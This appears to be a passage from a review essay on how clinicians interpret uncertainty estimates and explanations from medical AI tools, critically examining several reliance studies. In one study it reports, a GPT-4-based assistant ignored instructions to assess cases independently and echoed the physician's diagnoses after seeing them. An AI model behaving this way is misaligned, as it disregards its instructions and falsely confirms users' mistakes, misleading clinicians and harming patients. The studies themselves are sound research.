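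Sixteen people at a hospital tried the tool: twelve ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four registered nurses. They were good at finding the days on which the ward would have too many or too few staff, scoring 0.94 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right days. They were much worse at reading the uncertainty band, scoring 0.38 when asked on which days the forecast of care demand was least uncertain and 0.31 when asked on which days the forecast of absences was most uncertain. Many picked the day when the band reached its highest or lowest point instead of the day when it was widest or narrowest, and they kept making this mistake after reading a note that explained the band.

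A physician who read sepsis intervals this way would think an estimate of 60 to 70% was more uncertain than one of 10 to 50%, because the first interval is higher on the chart.

Another version of the tool also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out. The score for absences rose to 0.50, but the score for care demand fell to 0.28. Everyone used this version last, so practice could explain the higher score for absences.

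The band also made people less sure of their decisions, lowering their average confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. This could be a good result, since people should be less sure of a plan based on an uncertain forecast, but most of them had misread the band, and their confidence had no clear relation to how well they answered. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

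The participants were practising hospital staff, but they were planning shifts, not treating patients. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the questions, then measured comprehension and confidence. A study of sixteen people can't show how common the misreading is among physicians, though there is no obvious reason a physician with less time would do better.

### What clinicians say they want

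*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses motion and door sensors in the homes of older people to look for signs of infection, such as more trips to the bathroom at night. Urinary tract infections can cause confusion and falls in this group, and often go unnoticed until they are serious. The researchers showed 42 nurses three kinds of plot. The first had only the predicted probability. The second had an interval based on how much the parts of a model disagreed, averaging 60 percentage points wide, and the third had an interval from a variant of conformal prediction, averaging 20 points wide.

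The nurses were divided about the probability shown without an interval and mostly negative about the wide intervals. Most found the narrow intervals clear, trustworthy and useful. One said a smaller range would make them more inclined to use the plot for diagnosis.

This preference is understandable, but a narrow interval can still be uninformative. As Ugwu and colleagues write it, the formula for the conformal interval depends only on whether the predicted risk is above or below 50%. Every patient above 50% gets an interval around 75%, and every patient below it gets one around 25%. At the average width, patients with predicted risks of 55% and 95% would both get an interval of roughly 65 to 85%, which contains neither value. The survey asked the nurses for their opinions of the plots but not for decisions about patients, so it couldn't show whether such an interval would mislead them.

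In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed five cardiac critical-care clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that predicts cardiac arrest within the next ten minutes. The clinicians cared more about the source of the uncertainty than its amount, although the researchers had expected trust in a prediction to vary with the amount. Four of the five said they were less inclined to consider a model's output when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor that had fallen off the patient. All five wanted to know which measurements had changed the risk and which had changed the uncertainty.

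They also said that a rising risk would always make them reassess the patient, however uncertain the score was. This makes sense in intensive care, where reassessing a patient takes little effort and missing a cardiac arrest could be fatal. The decision would be harder if the next step were an invasive procedure.

All five clinicians first preferred a sketch that showed the risk with its error around it, but when they discussed what they would do for the patient, they talked mainly about the risk. A less intuitive sketch, which used space differently to emphasise the periods of low uncertainty, led them all to discuss how the risk and the uncertainty were related. They distrusted a sketch that varied the colour because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. A manufacturer that chose the display clinicians said they liked might therefore choose one whose uncertainty they ignore.

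These were practising clinicians, but they were commenting on sketches of a model their hospital was not yet using. The interviews covered trust and what they thought they would do, but did not test whether they would rely on the model at the right times.

### Percentages, frequencies, intervals and categories

A developer can show the man's 40% risk as a percentage, as a frequency ("40 of 100 patients like this one have sepsis"), as an interval or as a category such as "medium risk". A percentage is compact, but a label such as "40% confidence" doesn't make clear what it is a percentage of. To give a frequency, the developer has to specify the group being counted.

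There is some evidence that frequencies also help people decide when to follow a device's advice. In a study of skin cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, cited by Rollwagen and colleagues, people adjusted their reliance on the model more appropriately and were less influenced by their prior beliefs when the display expressed the model's uncertainty as a frequency. The effects varied with age and familiarity with statistics, so a format that works for a young, data-literate resident might help an older colleague less.

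Intervals contain more information than a single percentage, but they are probably the easiest of the four to misread. After watching people struggle with the band, Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing static intervals with simpler signals, which they did not test, such as colour-coded risk categories or a written warning that a forecast is very uncertain.

Categories are easy to read because the developer has already done part of the interpretation, but this also makes them less precise. If "medium" covers 20 to 50%, the man at 40% looks the same as a patient at 21%, while a patient at 51% looks different. A physician who gives antibiotics above 30% would treat the man but not the patient at 21%, and she couldn't distinguish them from the category alone. The label also has to make clear whether a category describes risk or uncertainty, since a yellow light beside the man's score might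 mean that his risk is moderate or that the estimate is uncertain.

### The experiment with 257 medical students

Researchers can only find out whether any of this improves decisions by giving people cases with known answers and including bad advice with some of them. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China.

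Each student worked through 15 cases, each with five possible drugs, only one of which was correct. The cases came from a bank of 817 questions used for teaching and for practitioner exams. For each case, students first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then received advice from the language model GPT-4o and divided the points again. The advice was right for 73.4% of the questions, while students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help. The payment rules rewarded students for stating their real beliefs.

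The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of four kinds of advice:

- a single recommendation, such as "medication B";
- two options with probabilities, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A";
- a single recommendation with an explanation;
- two options with probabilities and an explanation.

The explanations were short passages of medical reasoning. In one case, about a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack, the model gave atorvastatin 70% and fenofibrate 30%. The explanation then covered his cholesterol and triglyceride levels and the reasons for choosing each drug.

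The table shows accuracy, which Khanna and colleagues define as the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Single recommendation and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

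In the column for wrong advice, students in every format gave the correct drug an average of less than 20% of their points, the share it would have received if they had spread them evenly over all five drugs. Some students had started with the wrong drug, but even those whose first choice had been correct gave it an average of only 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation and 21.3% after wrong advice with one.

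### Did the probabilities help?

The probabilities made students less likely to follow wrong advice from the AI. Without explanations, accuracy when the advice was wrong was 18.2% with probabilities and 10.4% with a single recommendation. But the probabilities also led to slight under-reliance. When the advice was right, accuracy was 85.7% with probabilities and 89.0% without them.

Showing students the AI's probabilities lowered their accuracy by 3.3 points when its advice was right and raised it by 7.8 points when its advice was wrong. Because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 67.7% with probabilities and 68.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among students who also saw explanations, probabilities lowered overall accuracy from 72.1% to 70.4%, a significant difference.

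The balance would depend on the device's accuracy. If the gain and loss stayed the same, showing probabilities would leave average accuracy unchanged with a device that was right about 70% of the time. With a device that was right 90% of the time, probabilities would lower average accuracy by about 2 points, because there would be few mistakes to protect against. With one that was right 60% of the time, they would raise it by about 1 point. In practice, people would probably adjust to a better or worse device. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy if the probabilities prevented the most dangerous errors, but an exam with one correct drug can't show whether they would.

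Another reason for caution is that students may have benefited more from seeing an alternative than from seeing the uncertainty. The probabilities showed them the model's second choice, which the single recommendation left out. When the first choice was wrong, the second may sometimes have been right, and students could have gained by moving some of their points to it. A display with only the first choice and its probability, such as "medication B, 70% confident", would have separated the two effects.

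A useful uncertainty signal should make people less confident mainly when the advice is wrong. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence by adding the squares of the probabilities each student assigned to the five drugs, which gives 0.2 when the student divides the points equally and 1 when the student puts them all on one drug. Seeing the model's probabilities lowered confidence by about 0.055 when the advice was right and 0.034 when it was wrong. Students therefore became slightly more cautious in both cases, and the effect was no larger when the advice was wrong.

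### How much of the paradox holds up?

Khanna and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, which they call the AI transparency paradox. Averaged over both formats, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. They attribute this to fluency. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and readers take fluency as a sign that the answer is right. Explanations also raised students' confidence when the advice was wrong, from 0.840 to 0.886. These students were already very sure without explanations, since a score of 0.840 is roughly equivalent to putting 91% on one drug and 9% on another.

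This is good evidence that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong advice, at least among students answering exam questions. "Paradox" is a strong word for this, because anything that makes people follow advice more closely will help when the advice is good and hurt when it is bad. On average, the explanations improved accuracy by 3.3 points.

The most important claim for uncertainty displays is that explanations do more harm when shown with probabilities. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points for those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation removes the doubt a probability would otherwise create, so a student who might have been wary of "70% medication B" stops worrying about the other 30% after reading a good argument for medication B.

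The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The two effects have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the 3.5-point difference between them has a standard error of about 3.2 and could easily be due to chance. The students who saw probabilities also started from a higher accuracy without explanations (18.2% against 10.4%). In relative terms, explanations reduced their accuracy by 36% and the other students' by 30%. Even with explanations, students who saw probabilities were more accurate when the AI was wrong than students who saw a single recommendation (11.6% against 7.3%). The finding that the harm "more than doubles" therefore doesn't show that a device with explanations should hide its probabilities to protect clinicians from its mistakes.

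Another measure from the experiment gives the researchers better support. For each answer, they calculated how accurate a student would have to think the AI was to justify changing their mind by that much, and counted anything above 73% as over-reliance. When the advice was wrong, students over-relied in 75.8% of answers with a single recommendation and 63.5% with probabilities. Once students saw explanations, the rates were 77.0% and 76.2%, so the probabilities had almost no advantage left. But the difference in the explanations' effect between the two formats was significant only at the 10% level. The measure is also unfair to students who saw probabilities, because the researchers would count a student as over-reliant for taking a displayed "90% medication B" at face value.

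Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only when the AI's confidence is above 85%. They estimate that this would improve accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 points for explaining every answer. However, the 4.4 points appear to be the gain in only the 52% of cases above the cut-off. If the other cases gained nothing, the average gain over all cases would be about 2.3 points, less than the gain from explaining every answer. The same problem affects their proposal to give explanations only to less competent users, which is the basis for their headline claim that selective explanation would be worth 43% more than universal explanation.

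The participants were students, though the researchers often call them "physicians", and none was responsible for a patient. Khanna and colleagues think that busy physicians would be more susceptible to persuasive explanations, but physicians might also know more than the students and be harder to persuade. Unlike the surveys and interviews, the experiment measured accuracy and reliance directly.

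### A second opinion from other models

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of signal. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups. All assessed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious clinical errors into three of the six recommendations.

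The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know roughly how often to expect mistakes. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for the specific case, shown with a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

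Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning against an expert marking scheme. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a signal about an individual recommendation can improve physicians' reasoning, although the true benefit could be quite small.

The 7.6-point benefit covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much the nudge helped when ChatGPT was wrong. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points in each. If the nudge made physicians think harder about everything, it might have helped equally in all six. A low rating may also have led some physicians to reject good advice, with larger gains elsewhere hiding the loss. A developer would want to know which of these happened, because only the first would mean that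 the traffic light warned physicians about errors without side effects.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, while the rating changed from case to case. If most of the benefit came from the benchmark figure, a manufacturer could get it by adding one sentence to the labelling, without calculating anything for each case. Testing this would have required a group that saw only one of the cues.

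According to the trial's registration, as listed by ClinicalTrialsFinder, participants had to be fully or provisionally registered to practise in Pakistan and to have had at least 10 hours of training in using language models. These doctors had probably thought more about the models' mistakes than most clinicians have. The registration also gives a planned enrolment of 50, but the trial ended up with nearly 50% more physicians than planned. That is harmless if the researchers decided to expand the trial before seeing any results.

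Half of the recommendations in the trial contained a serious error, a much higher rate than a hospital would tolerate. Physicians may take a red light seriously when it appears in every second case, but they might respond differently if it appeared in one case in fifty, or if most red lights were false alarms. The trial measured the quality of reasoning on paper, so it doesn't show what would have happened to patients.

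### When the model is wrong and certain

Warnings based on a device's own confidence can alert clinicians only to errors in predictions where that confidence is low. Suppose a sepsis tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and marks 150 as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. Even if physicians corrected every error among the marked predictions, 40 unmarked errors would remain.

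These 40 errors can be more dangerous because they are unmarked. Before the tool had marks, a physician knew that one prediction in ten was wrong. Now only 40 of the 850 unmarked predictions are wrong, or about one in twenty, so she can reasonably trust an unmarked prediction more than before. This works well for the 810 patients whose predictions are correct, but it also makes her less likely to question the 40 wrong ones. The experts in the egRUE study had the same difficulty with the blood cells that the model got wrong with low uncertainty.

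Better calibration reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a well-calibrated tool is 95% sure of each of 100 answers, about five will still be wrong, and its confidence won't show which five. With a badly calibrated tool, the confident answers may be no more accurate than the rest, as seems to have happened in the student experiment. GPT-4o's confidence was above 85% in 52% of cases, and 74.4% of its answers in those cases were right, barely more than the 73.4% for all cases. (Khanna and colleagues sometimes call this cut-off the 85th percentile, but only 15% of cases could be above that.) About half of the model's wrong answers therefore came with confidence above 85%, so even a student who paid close attention to the confidence could have learned almost nothing about when to distrust the advice.

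Khanna and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty fails to protect users, but the probabilities they tested hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so even a perfect reader could not have used them well. The experiment shows what can happen when a developer displays a language model's own confidence without checking it, but leaves open how students would respond to probabilities that were well calibrated and varied with the difficulty of the case.

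Wrong advice can have a large effect on specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, however, and radiologists might trust their own hospital's software more or less.

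More experienced clinicians seem to be better protected from such errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which 20 radiology residents read written breast-imaging cases, reports that training level had a marked protective effect, though the researchers want larger studies to confirm it. Competence also helped in the student experiment. Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to competent students who had been unsure of their first answer, whose accuracy fell from 22.4% to 10.0%. But the less competent students ended up lower still, at 4.9% or 7.6% depending on how confident they had been. The competent students lost more because they started with higher accuracy.

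To catch mistakes the model makes confidently, a device needs a signal that does not depend on the model's confidence. It can check the data, for example by noting that a sensor has come off, which the cardiac clinicians already used to decide when to ignore a prediction. It can also compare the model's output with that of other models, as in the nudge trial. The researchers in that trial had inserted errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so ChatGPT's own confidence might not have revealed them, but three other models could still evaluate the recommendations.

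But checking a model's advice with other models is only a partial safeguard. Models trained on similar text or hospital records may make the same mistake. They will then agree, and the traffic light will be green. Errors that researchers plant in good advice may also be easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes on its own. A trial that used ChatGPT's own mistakes would be a harder test and closer to what physicians face.

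## Do explanations reduce over-reliance or add to it?

Developers hope that clinicians who see the reasons for a prediction will notice when one of them is bad. An explanation might then expose some of the confident errors that a probability cannot, as when a physician who knows about the man's seizure discounts a risk based on his lactate. But explanations may also make any answer more convincing, whether or not the reasons are sound. In the Wuhan experiment, medical students followed wrong advice more closely when GPT-4o explained it.

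To test whether explanations reduce over-reliance or add to it, researchers have to give clinicians the same right and wrong advice with and without an explanation, and count how many follow it. If the explanation makes clinicians follow wrong advice less and right advice as much as before, it works as a warning. If they follow both more, it is only persuasive. Few experiments allow this comparison, and some well-known results come from other comparisons.

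### Antidepressants and sore throats

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment in which 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation the researchers had written to look like a model's output. In four of those 12, the top recommendation was a drug that a panel of five experts considered a poor choice for that patient.

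The recommendations came with one of four explanations:

- none;
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes;
- four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction;
- prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

The table shows the clinicians' average scores, where 1 means always choosing a drug the experts rated best and 0 means always choosing a poor one. Without advice, they scored 0.357.

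| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice with a feature-based explanation lowered the score to 0.262, significantly below the score without advice. Wrong advice without an explanation also lowered the score, to 0.298. The difference of 0.036 between the two is about as large as its standard error (treating the conditions as independent), so it could easily be due to chance. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations are not enough to prevent over-reliance, which their data support better than the claim that explanations add to it.

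The clinicians also relied too little on correct advice. It raised their score only from 0.357 to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, although they would have scored 1 by following it every time. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The experiment may have encouraged this under-reliance, because the researchers labelled every recommendation as the output of a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how reliable the advice was.

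Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, review a telehealth experiment in which clinicians doubted good advice even when it was explained. In the experiment, 121 healthcare providers assessed patients for strep throat with an AI whose advice was always correct. For patients the tool judged negative, providers asked for a confirmatory test at an average rate of 0.30 when they used the Centor score, a checklist they already knew. The rate was 0.45 when they used the AI with an explanation of its general performance, and 0.51 when they saw how much each feature had contributed. They also trusted both AI displays less than the checklist. These figures don't include an unexplained AI, so the extra test requests may be due to the tool being unfamiliar.

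### Skin images and four kinds of explanation

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four displays among 623 lay people and 153 primary-care physicians. One display gave only the model's prediction and its confidence. The other three used a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the explanations. It received a separate image model's prediction and generated reasons for it, whether or not the prediction was correct.

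The lay people judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The model was right about ten of them. The table shows how much the model's help changed the lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
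| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People lost about 1.6 or 1.7 times as much when the model was wrong as they gained when it was right, whichever display they saw. The explanations changed how closely people followed the model but did little to help them tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Text had the best overall result because the model was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, lay people would do worse with text than with the bare prediction once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%.

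One example shows why reading the explanations didn't protect lay readers. The model had misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader could see some asymmetry in the picture but didn't know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely contained invented signs, but often relied on criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. To catch the error, a reader has to know how strongly a sign that is present suggests melanoma.

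Primary-care physicians should be better at this, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient. Their task was harder because they had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each image, and the images covered 34 conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With AI, this rose by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on accuracy with any of the displays.

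However, physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If they were about as accurate on the images the model got wrong, their accuracy on those images could have fallen by only about 11 points, even if the model had misled all of them every time. The result shows that wrong advice did little harm in this task, but not how the same physicians would respond to it when they would otherwise have been right.

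The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. The researchers call participants deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. Each physician saw two or three such images. A physician who saw two, ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both wrong and being counted as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects how little participants know about the images. This weakens the findings that deference was more common among the 320 medical students than among the physicians, and that deferential participants had performed worse before they saw any advice.

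For the physicians, the bare prediction raised accuracy by 25.8 points and the text by 17.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the text, so the study doesn't establish that text is worse. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, which is true of the averages.

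Text explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. When the model was wrong, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with text than with the other explanations. This could be valuable in practice because a physician who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis is more likely to ask a dermatologist.

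### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best evidence that explanations help physicians comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each, a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

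- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification;
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation, although the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

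The researchers' own figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model make this doubtful. The researchers also checked whether the reasons in each output were correct.

| Output | Right diagnosis, correct reasons | Right diagnosis, incorrect reasons | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
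| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little explanation (30.4% and 30.6%). Unlike the text shown to lay people, the reasoning didn't increase over-reliance, but it didn't reduce it either. If radiologists had been checking the steps, incorrect reasons should have made them doubt the diagnosis. Yet when the diagnosis was right, they agreed with it slightly more often when the reasons were incorrect (94.0%) than when they were correct (90.8%). The two sets of cases were different, so the small increase means little, but there is no sign that incorrect reasons made radiologists less likely to agree.

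Some of the improvement probably came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% for the first diagnosis in its list. Radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the reasons were correct. But when the researchers looked only at cases where all three outputs were correct or all three were incorrect, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second analysis leaves out the cases in which the format could matter most.

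The list of five diagnoses did badly. When its first diagnosis and the reasons for it were wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth even though they are trained to consider several. But the list's errors may simply have been more tempting, since its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, while the step-by-step output was wrong in only four.

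This result conflicts with the Wuhan experiment, where students who saw a second option did better when the first was wrong. Those students also saw a probability for each option, which a ranked list doesn't give. This may explain the difference, but no experiment has tested it directly. Still, a developer who wants to show alternatives would be wise to include calibrated probabilities.

### Explanations in a specialist's own terms

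Two studies gave dermatologists explanations based on the criteria they already use to assess moles. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), these explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with the same kind of AI without explanations. More trust is useful only if the advice is reliable, so this result alone doesn't show that the explanations helped patients.

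The later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), measured the accuracy of 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless moles they classified correctly) was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. The improvement was statistically significant but uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse, and 22 did the same.

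This is a fair test of whether explanations can help specialists, because it compares predictions with explanations to predictions alone. But an average over all cases can't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice or accepted more correct advice. The radiologists' results make the second seem more likely. That could still be a large benefit, since specialists often ignore advice they should take.

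### When dermatologists ignore good advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured under-reliance in 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through a German professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". After each rating, they saw the AI's rating on the same scale, without an explanation, and could change their own. The AI was right in 19 of the 24 cases, and the dermatologists knew its overall accuracy.

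In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them, or 10%. In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487, or 86%. Under-reliance left 1,245 errors uncorrected, while over-reliance created 82 new ones. The dermatologists' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, although they could have reached 79% by always agreeing with the AI.

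The scoring makes the dermatologists look a little more stubborn than they were, because any answer between 41 and 60 on the slider counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 58 for a melanoma had taken most of the AI's advice but still counted as not having switched. A move from 70 to 58 after wrong advice, however, counted as over-reliance. This may be why the dermatologists appeared to abandon right answers (14%) more readily than wrong ones (10%). When Küper and colleagues measured how far the slider moved, the dermatologists gave slightly more weight to right advice than to wrong advice, but little to either.

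More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A persuasive explanation might have been good for this group. If it had doubled how often they switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong, it would have corrected 139 more errors and caused 82 more. The same explanation could do great harm to lay people, who switch more easily and can't judge the reasons. It would also be dangerous for a specialist using a less accurate model.

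The experiment may also overstate how much clinicians under-rely on AI in practice. The AI made mistakes on randomly chosen images, regardless of their difficulty, and its apparent confidence was random too, so dermatologists could not tell when its advice was worth taking. The slider showed a position without evidence for it, which gave someone who already had an opinion little reason to change it.

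### Who should answer first?

Xu and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, a popular way to prevent over-reliance. When the AI's answer came first, the share of lay people they classed as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, though this difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians who saw language-model text, the share was 19 points higher. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

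Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 American physicians. Some physicians read the AI's assessment of a written case before giving their own, while others gave theirs first and then read the AI's as a second opinion. In both groups, the software could also show where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, with evidence for and against each diagnosis.

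Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, compared with 75% without AI. The 75% is the second-opinion group's own score before they saw the AI's assessment, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most for the patient, physicians did significantly better when the AI went first, by 8.9 points.

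This seems to contradict the advice to let the clinician go first, but the AI alone scored about 87%, well above the physicians, and clinicians who are drawn towards a better adviser will usually improve. The researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's assessments, so the trial can't show how the order affects clinicians' decisions when the advice is bad. Still, in the second-opinion group, scores on those decisions fell in 8% of cases after the physician consulted the AI and rose in 36%.

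Answering first may also make clinicians less willing to accept good advice. The dermatologists who ignored good advice had all committed to an answer before they saw it, which may be one reason so few of them switched. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved physicians' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Having clinicians answer first may therefore replace errors of over-reliance with errors of under-reliance, without reducing the total. It makes more sense when the clinician is about as good as the device, or when following the device's wrong advice would be especially dangerous.

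An AI's second opinion is also less useful if the AI has already seen the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI answered first and 48% when it had already seen the physician's answer, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A physician who sees the AI repeat her mistake may take this as confirmation. Developers can avoid the problem by having the software store its assessment before it receives the clinician's.

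A physician who orders a test, such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore, can write down her own estimate before she opens the result. This isn't possible when an unprompted alert brings her to the patient, because she has already seen the AI's output.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

Responsibility for the diagnosis might make physicians check the advice if explanations don't. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases and then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. When the two diagnoses differed, physicians could revise their own.

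A control group received no specific statement about responsibility. Another group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and a third read that physicians shared it equally with the AI's developers. The last group, which the researchers call "dynamic", saw reminders about responsibility when a physician and the AI disagreed.

Final accuracy was 59.2% in the control group, 59.6% among physicians with full responsibility, 49.6% among those with equal responsibility and 71.7% in the dynamic group. The fall with equal responsibility was not quite significant. The dynamic group's 12.5-point gain over the control group was significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 20.7 points.

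In this trial, physicians who knew they were fully responsible did no better than the control group. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the liability a warning can shift to physicians is enough on its own to make them check more carefully. But with only 24 physicians in each group, we can't rule out an improvement of up to about 10 points, and none of them faced a real lawsuit.

The dynamic result is promising because the reminder appears only when a physician has a specific reason to think again. It is less clear that the reminder reduced over-reliance, because Liu and Wu don't separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. Physicians in both the dynamic and the equal-responsibility groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the others. The dynamic group became more accurate and the equal-responsibility group possibly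 less so, but the published averages don't show why. The dynamic reminder may have helped physicians reject bad advice or accept good advice.

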